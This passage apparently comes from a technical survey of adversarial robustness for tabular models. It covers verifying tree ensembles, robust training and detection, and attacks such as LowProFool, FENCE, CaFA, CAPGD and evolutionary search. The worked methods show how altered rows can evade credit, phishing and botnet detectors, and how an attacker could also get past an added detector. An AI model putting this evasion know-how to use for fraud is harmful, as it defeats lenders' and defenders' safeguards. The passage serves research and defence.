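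Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. The puzzle is a list of m clauses, each with three true-or-false conditions. A clause holds if at least one of its conditions does, and the task is to make all the clauses hold together. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs +1 if the clause holds and −m if it fails. The ensemble's score is the sum of these outputs, which is m if every clause holds and −1 or lower if any fails. A row with a positive score exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding such rows would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

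The result concerns the worst case, and trained models may be much easier to analyze. If every feature has a monotonic constraint, as in Hall's credit model, a single prediction is enough to determine whether any change within given limits flips the row.

### The integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues find the smallest change with a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each split gets a variable p that records which side of the threshold the row is on. In the three-tree example, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ equal 1 when the row is at or below 0.50, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, and 0 otherwise. The total score is 3 − 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃). The program that minimises the total change (the L1 distance, or sum of the absolute changes) is then

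minimise 0.03 − 0.01p₁ − 0.02p₂ + 0.05p₃
subject to p₁ ≤ p₂ and 3 − 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) > 0.

The first constraint keeps the thresholds consistent, since a value at or below 0.50 is also at or below 0.52. The second requires the prediction to flip, so at most one p can equal 1. Three assignments satisfy both constraints. Setting all three variables to 0 requires a change of 0.03, setting only p₃ to 1 requires 0.08, and setting only p₂ to 1 requires 0.01. The smallest is the change found above. For L∞, the program adds one variable that must be at least as large as the change in every feature, and minimises that variable.

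Deeper trees need a variable for each leaf as well. Constraints force exactly one leaf per tree to be active and make the splits on its path agree with it. A solver can then discard large groups of assignments without trying each one.

When the solver finishes, the change it returns is provably the smallest that flips the model's prediction. If the solver instead reports that the constraints can't all hold, no adversarial row exists, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) explains.

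The program can include some rules about feasible rows. One extra equation can require exactly one of K one-hot columns to equal 1, which prevents an applicant from having two types of employment. A rule such as "total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt" would need further variables for the amounts themselves, because the existing variables record only which interval a value falls in.

### Faster bounds from overlapping leaves

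Kantchelian and colleagues tested their program only on images of handwritten digits. Four years later, Chen and colleagues ran it on tables and compared it with a faster method that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest change.

The simplest such bound adds up the most harmful output that each tree could give within the allowed changes. If this total doesn't flip the prediction, no allowed change can. But different trees may need contradictory feature values to reach their most harmful outputs. Suppose the tree that splits x1 at 0.52 worked the other way round, with +1 at or below the threshold and −1 above it. The row (0.49, 0.35) would then score +1. If each feature may change by up to 0.04, each x1 tree can output −1 on its own, and the x2 tree stays at +1. The simple bound is therefore −1, which suggests a possible flip. But the two x1 trees can't output −1 together, because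 x1 would have to be both at most 0.50 and above 0.52. The lowest score the row can actually get is +1, so it is safe.

Chen and colleagues remove such contradictions with a graph. Each leaf within reach becomes a point, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of leaves that are all joined to one another. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes share a common region, so a clique with one leaf from each tree is a combination that some real-valued row can reach.

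Listing all the cliques would give the exact answer but can take exponential time. The method instead merges a few trees at a time, keeps only the combinations that overlap, and applies the simple bound to the merged groups. In the example, merging the two x1 trees raises the bound from −1 to +1. Further rounds of merging tighten the bound until it is exact, and the user can stop after any round. A binary search then finds the largest change size that the method can certify as safe.

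The table gives results for ordinary gradient-boosted models. Distances are average L∞ values on features scaled between 0 and 1, and times are per row. The attack is a black-box search that needs only the predicted class.

| Dataset | Trees | Attack found | Exact smallest change | Time, exact | Clique bound | Time, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
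| Diabetes | 20 | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.061 s | 0.042 | 0.018 s |
| Web spam | 100 | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.40 s |
| Forest cover | 80 | 0.058 | 0.028 | 355 s | 0.022 | 3.4 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |

On the diabetes data, the smallest change that flips a row moves no feature by more than 4.9% of its range, on average. With the ranges given earlier, that is at most about 10 points of glucose, 3.3 points of body mass index and 3 years of age. A repeat glucose test could plausibly differ by about 10 points.

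The attack sometimes finds a change far larger than the smallest one that would flip the row. Its changes are about 35 times as large as the smallest on web spam and about five times as large on HIGGS. The exact figures for HIGGS and forest cover come from only 50 rows because the solver was so slow. If an attack finds no change within a given limit, that is therefore poor evidence that a tree model is safe within that limit.

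The theoretical bound does not predict these running times well. Chen and colleagues prove that exact verification of K trees with n leaves each and d features takes at most on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d steps, whichever is smaller. For the diabetes model, which has 20 trees of up to 32 leaves and 8 features, that is about 7 × 10²⁴ steps, but the solver took a sixteenth of a second. The times also depend on the hardware and solvers of 2019, so their growth from small models to large ones is more informative than their absolute values.

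*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that most methods of this kind handle only two classes. Chen and colleagues handled data with more classes, such as the seven types of forest, by comparing the row's class with each of the others in turn.

### A search that can stop early

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, which looks for the highest or lowest score a model can give under any limits the user sets on the features. It builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time, always extending the one with the highest total of the outputs so far and the best output still possible from each remaining tree.

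In the original three-tree example, suppose x1 and x2 may each change by up to 0.005. No tree can then change its output, so the best possible total is −1, which proves to Veritas that no flip exists. If the limit is 0.02, the tree that splits x1 at 0.50 can switch to +1. This raises the best total to +1, and the search returns a row with x1 just above 0.50.

If Veritas runs out of time, it still gives an upper bound on the score, taken from the best unfinished combination, and usually a concrete row whose score is close to that bound. The clique method gives a concrete row only if it finishes.

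Devos and colleagues measured smallest changes only on digit images, where they proved the answer optimal in 99% of cases. On tables, they searched for the model's highest score under random limits on the features, with 2,160 problems for each of four datasets and models of 25 to 500 trees. With 30 seconds per problem, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as the clique method. It was also faster in 98% of cases on three datasets and 90% on HIGGS. These problems are harder than checking the neighbourhood of one row because the allowed inputs can reach far more leaves.

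The same search can also measure how much a prediction changes, which a decision threshold would not reveal. One model predicted a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. Veritas found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge" raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude. The training data probably contained few videos with all five words, so the prediction may be a sum of effects that the model learned from quite different videos. The search proves that the model's prediction changes this much, but not that such a video would be popular.

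### What a proof covers

A proof of the smallest change that flips a row holds only for the measure of distance it uses. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a digit classifier by adding adversarial images with a limited number of changed pixels to its training data. The new model resisted changes to a few pixels much better, but small changes spread over many pixels flipped its predictions more easily.

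The scaling of the features matters just as much. In the credit card table, the largest September payment among the test customers was about 577,000 Taiwan dollars. If each feature is scaled by its range, even an L∞ limit of 0.01 lets the search change a September payment by nearly 5,800 dollars. Three-quarters of customers paid less than that in the month, so the search could reduce most customers' payments to zero.

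A proof also applies only to the model as the analyst encoded it, which may differ from the one in use. The programs above assume that every feature has a numerical value, so a certificate for a credit card customer would not cover a blank repayment status, the fault that sharply cut scores in Hall's model. The decision threshold must also match. Gradient boosting uses a sigmoid function to turn the sum of the leaf values into a probability, with a sum of 0 giving 0.5. A lender who refuses applicants at a probability of 0.30 must therefore test whether the sum crosses −0.85 rather than 0. Rounding near a split can matter too, and Kantchelian and colleagues step 0.0001 past the edge to avoid rounding errors.

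The programs search all real-valued rows unless the analyst adds rules, and most of those rows are not feasible. A certificate of stability is still valid, because if no row within the limit flips the prediction, no feasible row does. But a flip that the programs find may disappear once ages must be whole numbers and debts must add up, and the smallest feasible flip may be much further from the original row.

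These methods also cannot show that the original label still applies after the change, for example when a patient's glucose is ten points higher.

### Sensitivity to chosen features

An auditor may care more about whether sex, age or postcode can alter any applicant's score than about the effect of small changes to one applicant's row. Checking this requires searching the whole input space for a sensitive pair, which is two rows that agree on every feature outside a chosen set but receive clearly different scores.

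Earlier verifiers for this problem could only determine whether such a pair exists. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* that an auditor learns little about the whole model from one pair. Their tool, XCount, counts the boxes that have a partner. Two boxes are partners if they differ only in the chosen features, are separated by at most d thresholds, and have scores more than G apart.

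A count is hard to interpret without the values of d and G. Suppose x1 is the chosen feature in the original three-tree model. With d = 1 and G = 1, all six boxes count, because crossing either x1 threshold moves the score by 2. With d = 2 and G = 3, only the four boxes at the two ends of the x1 scale count, because moving from one end to the other changes the score by 4. With d = 1 and G = 3, the count is zero.

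XCount splits the problem into parts, counts each one and combines the results into an estimate with a guaranteed margin of error and level of confidence. Naik and colleagues tested it on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using models with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and report it was about ten times faster than the alternatives. They also found that regularised models had lower counts, as one would expect if the count reflects a real property of the model.

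The count gives every box the same weight, so the narrow strip between 0.50 and 0.52 counts as much as everything below 0.50, even if no applicant falls inside the strip. The count also measures distance by the number of thresholds crossed, so a small change in a feature where the trees have many splits looks larger than a big change where they have few. A high count is a good reason to look further, but it does not measure the share of applicants whose scores depend on the chosen feature.

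Naik and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses a mixed-integer program to search for sensitive pairs close to the distribution of the data. Such pairs are more useful to an auditor than pairs far from any real data. They may still be infeasible, though, because a row can resemble real ones in most respects and break an exact rule.

### Training with safer splits

An ordinary tree learner chooses the split that best separates the classes in the training data, even if many rows are barely on the correct side of it. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ten points on a plane. A horizontal split classifies eight correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that small changes could make every prediction wrong. A vertical split classifies only seven correctly, but those seven stay correct under the same changes.

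Their method scores each candidate split by its worst case. Rows within ε of the threshold could end up on either side, and trying every arrangement would take too long. For boosted trees, the method tries four: leave these rows where they are, move them all left, move them all right, or move each to the opposite side. It keeps the lowest of the four scores for each split and picks the split where that score is highest. Because it tries only four arrangements, it can miss the true worst case.

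Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, train against a guaranteed bound instead. For trees with one split, they calculate the worst case exactly. Each such tree uses a single feature, so they group the trees by feature, find the worst combined output of each group and add these together. With T trees, this takes on the order of T log T steps per row. In the example with the reversed tree, the outputs of the two x1 trees sum to 0, +2 or 0 as x1 rises, so their worst combined output is 0. The x2 tree adds +1, which makes the exact worst case +1. For deeper trees they use the simple tree-by-tree bound, and training makes it tight. On the diabetes data, the bound and the exact error under attack were both 35.7%.

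Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *Treant*, likewise build the attack into the loss that the learner minimises at each step.

Andriushchenko and Hein compared four kinds of boosted trees. The table leaves out the trees trained on a mix of clean and attacked rows, which made more errors under attack than either robust method on these three datasets. Each cell gives the percentage of test rows the model got wrong, first with the rows unchanged and then under the strongest possible attack within ε.

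| Dataset | ε | Ordinary trees | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.7 / 13.1 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
| cod-rna (RNA sequences) | 0.025 | 3.4 / 37.6 | 10.2 / 24.2 | 6.9 / 21.3 |

Among diabetes patients whom the model had classified correctly, the attack success rate falls from 42% with ordinary trees to about 12% with Andriushchenko and Hein's trees, but accuracy on unchanged rows also falls by 4.6 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 154 patients, so the difference in accuracy would be seven people and could easily vary with another split of the data.

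Larger tables give more reliable estimates of the accuracy lost to robust splits. In the paper on robust splits, accuracy on cod-rna fell from 96.5% to 88.0% on 271,617 test rows, which more than triples the errors. On HIGGS it fell from 76.0% to 70.9% on 500,000 rows. Accuracy on diabetes rose from 77.3% to 78.6%, a difference of only two patients.

For cod-rna, the average smallest change that flips a prediction rose modestly, from 0.034 to 0.054, while errors on unchanged rows increased by about 23,000. A lender who expects few attacks would probably reject such a trade-off.

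The choice of ε also assumes something about the labels. Chen and colleagues trained their diabetes model with ε = 0.2, which treats patients as equivalent when their glucose differs by up to 40 points and their body mass index by up to 13. Those differences help predict diabetes, but robust training at this ε penalises the model for using some of that information. The accuracy of their single-tree model for the same data fell from 74.7% to 68.8%.

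### Detecting unusual combinations of leaves

Another defence leaves the model alone and checks each incoming row. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, start from the number of leaf combinations a row could reach, taking one leaf from each tree. On a California housing table with eight features, a model with six trees had 62,248 possible combinations, and one with eight trees had 385,214. The table has about 20,600 rows, so most combinations never occur in training. Devos and colleagues suggest that attacks exploit these unseen combinations by making a small, well-chosen change that moves a row into different leaves in many trees at once, giving it a combination unlike that of any real row.

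Their detector records the leaves that each correctly classified training row reaches. For a new row, it looks at the training rows in the predicted class and finds the one that shares the most leaves. The score is the number of trees in which the two still differ:

OC-score(x) = min over reference rows r in the predicted class of (number of trees where x and r reach different leaves).

If the score exceeds a chosen limit, the system withholds its prediction. The method needs no second model.

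Suppose the training data for the original three-tree model contain no row with x1 between 0.50 and 0.52. The flipped row, with x1 just above 0.50, reaches the leaves +1, −1 and +1. An ordinary positive row reaches +1, +1 and +1, which differs in one leaf, so the score is 1. That is a weak signal, but in a model with 100 trees an attacked row might differ from every training row in dozens of leaves.

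Devos and colleagues tested the detector on eight datasets, two of them image datasets, with XGBoost, ordinary random forests and random forests trained for robustness. They used Veritas to make three sets of attacked rows, one with the smallest changes that flip the prediction and two with changes of up to two and five times the median smallest change. A row that barely flips has a score near the decision threshold, so a simple check for uncertain predictions could catch it. Larger changes can make the model confidently wrong. They report that their detector beat four alternatives, including that uncertainty check and two general methods for finding outliers.

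A high score means that a row is unusual, but some honest applicants are unusual too. The detector could also miss attacks that produce ordinary rows. For example, Hall's customer 18421, with her repayment status falsely reset to 0, would probably reach familiar leaves.

The search that produced the attacked rows in this experiment ignored the detector. An attacker with full access to the model and the reference rows could account for the detector by adding one linear constraint to the integer program, which already has a variable for every leaf. The constraint would require the changed row to share most of its leaves with a chosen training row. The solver would then return the smallest change that flips the prediction and passes the detector's check, or prove that none exists for that training row. A defender could run the same program to measure how much protection the detector adds.

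## Gradient attacks on neural tabular models under data constraints

Neural networks lack the fixed cut points that an exact search would list, so most attacks on neural tabular models follow the gradient instead. Researchers borrowed this method from image recognition, then spent several years modifying it so that it would not produce impossible rows.

### What a gradient shows, and what it ignores

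Training software works backwards through a network's layers to calculate how the error changes with each weight. Continuing the same calculation back to the input gives how the error changes with each feature.

An applicant has 50,000 euros of mortgage debt, 30,000 of card debt and 80,000 of total debt, and the network correctly predicts default. Suppose that, with debts measured in units of 100,000 euros, the slopes of the network's error are 0 for mortgage debt, −3 for card debt and −4 for total debt. Cutting card debt alone by 0.01, or 1,000 euros, then raises the error by about 0.03.

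An image attack changes each feature according to that feature's own gradient. With an L2 limit of 0.1, the step that raises the error most cuts card debt by 6,000 euros and total debt by 8,000. The altered applicant then has debts of 50,000 and 24,000 euros, which add up to 74,000, but a declared total of 72,000. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard image attack, repeats such steps and pulls the row back within the limit each time, but it does not keep the total equal to the sum of the debts.

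Categorical fields fail in a similar way, because a small step turns a yes/no value into a fraction. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an altered phishing page whose field for using a "mailto" function has a value of 0.5. In the same row, 100% of the page's links are empty, yet 20% lead to other sites.

### LowProFool: weighting changes by importance

LowProFool, the 2019 method that tries to hide changes from an expert, minimises

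g(r) = ℓ(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖.

Here r is the change to row x, t is the class the attacker wants, and ℓ is the network's error measured against t. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each feature's change by its importance weight in v, and λ sets how much those weighted changes count. The algorithm runs gradient descent on this function for a fixed number of steps and clips each feature to its observed range. It returns the row with the smallest weighted change among those that flipped the prediction.

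*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* compares LowProFool with DeepFool on 250 rows from each of four credit tables. LowProFool flipped 86% to 97% of the predictions, while DeepFool flipped almost 100%. LowProFool's weighted changes were 20% to 60% smaller than DeepFool's, but its unweighted changes were larger. Because LowProFool minimises the weighted measure directly, the smaller weighted changes confirm that the optimisation worked but don't show that an expert would miss them. On the Australian Credit table, the average weighted change was nearly four times the distance to the nearest other applicant.

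In the same tests, the fast gradient sign method flipped no predictions on two of the tables and 19% on German Credit. Ballet and colleagues concluded that it doesn't work on tabular data. The choice of model or step size may explain the poor results, since the method did far better when He and colleagues later ran it against logistic regression.

Ballet and colleagues dropped unordered categorical features and treated integers as continuous. The objective of their attack, LowProFool, has no term linking one feature to another, so the attack could violate the debt-sum constraint as easily as PGD does.

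### FENCE: moving dependent features together

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, sort features into families that have to change together. Their attack has two versions. Write Z for the network's raw output for the malicious class, before it becomes a probability. One version minimises Z(x + δ) with ‖δ‖₂ no larger than a fixed limit. The other has no fixed limit and minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c · max(0, Z(x + δ)),

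where c sets the weight on evading the model. In both, x + δ must be feasible.

At each iteration, FENCE picks the changeable feature with the steepest slope. If that feature belongs to a family, FENCE changes the family's representative feature and recalculates the others. On the loan row, an analyst could make card debt the representative, and FENCE would recompute the total after each change. If the new row is too far from the original, FENCE halves the change until the row is within the allowed distance.

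Chernikova and Oprea tested this on CTU-13, a set of network logs that includes traffic from botnets, groups of infected computers under an attacker's control. Each row summarises a computer's traffic in 756 features. The attack, FENCE, could change only the 432 features that describe sent traffic, and only by adding connections. The neural network had detected 397 of the 407 malicious test rows, and FENCE evaded it 99% of the time at an L2 distance of 16. One evasion took 12 extra connections on port 443, the usual port for secure web traffic.

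These rows are fairly realistic, since an infected computer can send extra traffic without altering the logs. In a second test, on malicious web domains, Chernikova and Oprea had only the finished features, not the underlying traffic. They counted a row as feasible if its features obeyed the arithmetic, for example if the content shares summed to 1.

FENCE keeps only the relations that an analyst has written into it, and each kind of family needs its own update rule.

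### CaFA: learning the rules from the table

CaFA extracts the rules automatically. Its objective is to find a change δ such that

M(x + δ) ≠ y, x + δ satisfies T, and cost(δ) ≤ B,

where M is the model, T the set of rules and B the budget. The rules are denial constraints, a tool from database research. Each one lists comparisons between two rows that cannot all hold at once. For the loan table, one might state that no applicant can have at least as much mortgage debt and card debt as another but a lower total.

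Such a rule only approximates the sum, because denial constraints contain no addition. The row with debts of 50,000 and 24,000 and a total of 72,000 breaks the rule only if the table contains a suitable applicant to compare it with, such as one with debts of 50,000 and 23,500 and a total of 73,500. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that defenders could add features computed by formulas that these constraints can't express.

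The mining software tolerates a few exceptions to each rule, so that one malformed record doesn't remove a useful rule. To choose how many rules to keep, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how many real test customers in a table of bank customers satisfied every mined rule. They then altered the records of customers who had passed so that each broke one of four handwritten rules (for example, that students are single and no older than 35), and measured how many of the altered records the mined rules rejected.

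| Mined constraints | Real customers accepted | Corrupted customers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the set of 5,000. It rejects about one real customer in eight and lets through a quarter of the corrupted ones.

The attack starts with a version of PGD adapted to tables. It scales each step to the feature's range, rounds integer features to whole numbers and selects exactly one category for each categorical feature. Numerical features can move by at most a thirtieth of their range. To keep the number of changed features low, an optional extension reruns the attack and freezes the least useful feature each time. A logic solver then frees as few of the row's features as it can, up to half of them, and searches for values that satisfy every mined rule. The solver doesn't use the model's prediction, so this repair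 can undo the flip.

Ben-Tov and colleagues report more feasible flips than earlier attacks, but they judged feasibility by the same mined rules that CaFA enforces. Their test on 11 real phishing pages is more independent. They tried to rebuild each page by hand to match its altered row, and six then evaded the detector. The mined rules didn't help here. A version of the attack that only kept the number of changed features low did at least as well, because the mining had missed subtle relations between the shares of different links.

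### CAPGD: penalties, adaptive steps and repair

In 2024, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, returned to handwritten rules but built them into the function that the attack maximises. Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) maximises

L′(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω),

where h is the network, y the true class and ω each rule in turn. A penalty is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

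| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| A and B | the sum of the two penalties |
| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |

In a table of loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform, the term must be 36 or 60 months, and a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. If an altered row has a term of 40 months and 12 open accounts out of 10, its penalty is 4 + 2 = 6. The formula as written adds months to accounts, so the units affect which rule the attack repairs first.

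With xₖ as the row after k steps, each iteration computes

zₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η∇L′(xₖ))
xₖ₊₁ = R(P(xₖ + 0.75(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))).

If a row is farther from the original than the allowed distance ε, the projection P moves it back to that distance. The term with weight 0.25 is momentum, which carries over part of the previous move and makes the search less likely to stall.

The repair R handles equalities, which a penalty alone rarely satisfies exactly. If a rule has a single feature on its left side, R sets that feature equal to the right side. The repaired row may lie beyond ε, and Simonetto and colleagues state that the attack then brings it back within that limit.

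The step size η starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, CAPGD halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L′, or if the best L′ has stopped improving while η stayed the same. In a run of ten iterations, the first checkpoint comes after three, so η is halved if even one of those steps fails to raise L′.

CAPGD runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random point within ε, in case the first start leads only to invalid rows. Each run returns the row with the highest L′, which may be invalid because a large model error can outweigh a small penalty. The algorithm as printed could therefore discard a valid row that flips the prediction and return one that fails the final check.

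An earlier attack from the same group, CPGD, used the same kind of penalty but reduced accuracy very little. On a table of web addresses, it cut one network's accuracy from 93.6% to only 91.9%, while CAPGD cut it to 10.9%. Across all the tests, CAPGD found valid flips for 6,597 rows on which CPGD and LowProFool both failed. It also found valid flips for every row where the other two succeeded, which was 132 rows for CPGD and 3 for LowProFool.

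The comparison is a little unfair to CPGD. Its step size follows a fixed schedule that, with the ten iterations allowed here, shrinks the step tenfold each time. The ten step sizes sum to about 0.11ε, while CAPGD's first step alone is 2ε.

### One iteration on the loan row

This example uses the applicant with 80,000 euros of debt again and assumes that the slopes of the network's error stay at 0, −3 and −4. With ε set to 0.1, or 10,000 euros, η is 0.2. The original row satisfies the sum rule, so the first step follows only the network's slopes and produces the impossible total of 72,000 euros. The full iteration starts from that result. Amounts in the table are in thousands of euros.

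| Stage | Mortgage | Card | Total | Total minus sum | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 50.0 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening step | 50.0 | 24.0 | 72.0 | −2.0 | 10.0 |
| Gradient step, projected | 48.2 | 22.3 | 73.9 | +3.4 | 10.0 |
| Momentum, projected | 48.9 | 22.9 | 73.1 | +1.3 | 10.0 |
| Repair | 48.9 | 22.9 | 71.8 | 0 | 10.9 |
| Correction to the limit | 49.0 | 23.5 | 72.5 | 0 | 10.0 |

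After the first step the total is too low, so the penalty pushes the debts down and the total up. This changes the slopes of L′ to −1, −4 and −3. Mortgage debt now moves too, although the network's own slope for it is zero. The gradient step overshoots and leaves the total too high. Momentum and projection reduce the gap, and the repair closes it by setting the total to the sum of the two debts.

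The final correction shrinks all three changes by the same proportion, which preserves the sum because the original row obeyed the rule and the rule is linear. The same shrinking could again break a nonlinear rule such as "monthly payment equals loan divided by term".

Requiring the row to be feasible barely weakens the attack here. The final row raises the network's error by 0.496, compared with 0.500 for the impossible row and 0.497 for the best feasible row within the limit. If the network had originally given the applicant a default probability of 0.60, the attack would lower it to about 0.37.

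### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the rows that CAPGD failed to flip. MOEVA is a slower evolutionary search that generates new altered rows from earlier ones and keeps the most promising. In a comparison that also included a graph-based search, 477 rows were flipped only by CAPGD and 953 only by MOEVA.

Simonetto and colleagues used four tables:

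| Table | Task | Rows | Features | Relations between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | Lending Club loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 |
| CTU | Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| WiDS | Survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 30 |

The attacks targeted five neural architectures on each table and could change a row by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weighs features against one another. RLN learns a separate regularisation strength for each weight, STG learns which features to drop, and VIME first trains on unlabelled rows.

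The attacks cover only rows from the class that matters to an attacker or a patient: phishing addresses, unpaid loans, botnet traffic and patients who died. Each cell below gives the percentage of those rows that the model classified correctly, first with no attack, then after CAPGD, then after CAA. An invalid row counts as a failed attack.

| Table | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
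| URL | 93.6 / 10.9 / 8.9 | 94.4 / 12.6 / 10.8 | 92.5 / 56.3 / 49.5 | 93.3 / 72.6 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 19.3 / 11.0 |
| LCLD | 69.5 / 27.1 / 7.9 | 68.3 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 67.0 / 2.6 / 2.4 | 66.4 / 55.5 / 53.6 | 67.4 / 6.3 / 0.4 |
| CTU | 95.3 / 95.3 / 95.3 | 97.8 / 97.8 / 94.0 | 95.1 / 95.1 / 40.8 | 95.3 / 95.3 / 95.3 | 96.1 / 96.1 / 0.0 |
| WiDS | 75.5 / 48.0 / 45.9 | 77.5 / 61.8 / 60.9 | 72.3 / 51.4 / 50.3 | 77.6 / 65.1 / 63.8 | 79.7 / 10.2 / 5.3 |

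CAPGD finds most of the successful adversarial examples on three of the tables but none on CTU, where MOEVA finds them all. Robustness also depends heavily on the architecture. On the loan table, RLN's accuracy falls to zero, while STG's falls by only 13 points.

Simonetto and colleagues report that CAA is up to five times as fast as MOEVA alone, cutting the time from 50 seconds to 10 for RLN on the loan table. Over all 20 combinations, CAA takes about 25% less time in total. It saves 54% on URL, 47% on LCLD and 27% on WiDS, but takes 13% longer on CTU, where the time spent on the CAPGD stage is wasted.

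These accuracies cover only one class, so a model that labelled every address phishing would score 100% under any attack. The same problem may affect a further test, in which Simonetto and colleagues trained models on attacked rows and synthetic ones. Three of the five WiDS models kept 100% accuracy under CAA. They may be robust, or they may predict death for nearly every patient, and measuring their accuracy on survivors would show which.

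### When a failed attack looks like a robust model

The models look safest on CTU, but much of that safety depends on how long the attack searches. When Simonetto and colleagues raised MOEVA's budget from 100 to 1,000 iterations, RLN's accuracy fell from 94.0% to zero and VIME's from 40.8% to 0.2%. TabTransformer and STG stayed above 95%.

The way an analyst writes the rules can also stop an attack. Two of the CTU rules require one sum of features to equal another. CAPGD's repair skips them because it only works on equations with a single feature on the left side. CAPGD failed on all five models even when either of these rules was the only one in force. Moving all but one feature to the right side would let the repair set the remaining feature. That wouldn't be enough, because the table's 324 rules about minimums, maximums and totals blocked nearly every CAPGD attack by themselves.

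FENCE had evaded a simpler network on the same 756 features by updating each feature family directly. Simonetto and colleagues took their CTU features from that work, but they describe CPGD and MOEVA as the only published attacks that support feature constraints. They didn't run FENCE, so it is unknown whether it would succeed where CAPGD fails.

CaFA overturned a similar conclusion by Sheatsley and colleagues, who had argued that automatically learned rules make models harder to attack. They had reported a success rate of at most 60% on phishing data under such rules, but Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with the same kind of rules. Low success rates from older gradient attacks on constrained tables are therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

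### From a flipped row to a security weakness

A high success rate can also mislead, most obviously when the rules are incomplete and impossible rows count as successes. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 28 enforced relations between features, and only 13 of those also enforced fixed features and valid types and ranges. Rules that are too strict cause the opposite error, because they exclude possible rows that flip the prediction.

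LowProFool, FENCE, CaFA and CAPGD all need white-box access. An outsider could attack a surrogate instead, and Simonetto and colleagues tested this by submitting rows built against their five networks to tree models. XGBoost's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 9.4% on the loan table, but only from 97.3% to 97.1% on CTU. These figures come from whichever of the five networks lowered accuracy the most, and an outsider wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

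Which features an attack may change can by itself determine the result. For the loan table, Simonetto and colleagues held fixed 19 features that Lending Club controls, which is a sensible guess at what a borrower can't alter. The table contains only loans that Lending Club had accepted, so a flipped prediction doesn't show that an applicant could have passed the original screening.

A row that satisfies every rule may still fail a check outside the model. The altered loan row above has a correct total but understates the card debt by 6,500 euros. A lender that compares applications with credit bureau records would probably notice.

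## Attacks that use only the model's outputs, and the cost of changing a row

A fraudster usually has only black-box access to a bank's model. Evolutionary search uses the model's scores, while boundary search requires only its decisions. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches mostly on a surrogate model.

### Evolving rows from their scores

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) introduced MoEvA2, or MOEVA, the evolutionary search that Simonetto and colleagues combined with a gradient attack. The search minimises three quantities at once: the model's score for the original class, the distance from the prototype row, and the total violation of the table's rules.

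The search uses a genetic algorithm, R-NSGA-III, according to *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023). It keeps a population of altered rows. In each generation, it combines and randomly changes them to make new rows, then queries the model for each new row's score. Algorithms in this family first keep the rows that no other row dominates. One row dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

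Suppose a lender refuses applicants who score 0.30 or more, and the prototype row scores 0.45. One generation might contain these rows:

| Row | Score | Distance | Rule violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2 |
| D | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |

B dominates D, so the search discards D first. A succeeds if the distance limit is at least 0.40. B would still be refused and C breaks a rule, but either could produce a better row in the next generation. A search that summed the three objectives might discard both. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that an earlier attack of this kind needed hand-tuned weights for its objectives, which MoEvA2 does not need.

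The search stops after a set number of generations. With 100 new rows per generation, the 1,000 generations that defeated two botnet detectors in the previous section would take 100,000 queries for each attacked row.

### Following the boundary with yes or no

Boundary searches start from a row that the model already accepts, such as another applicant's, and move it towards the refused row.

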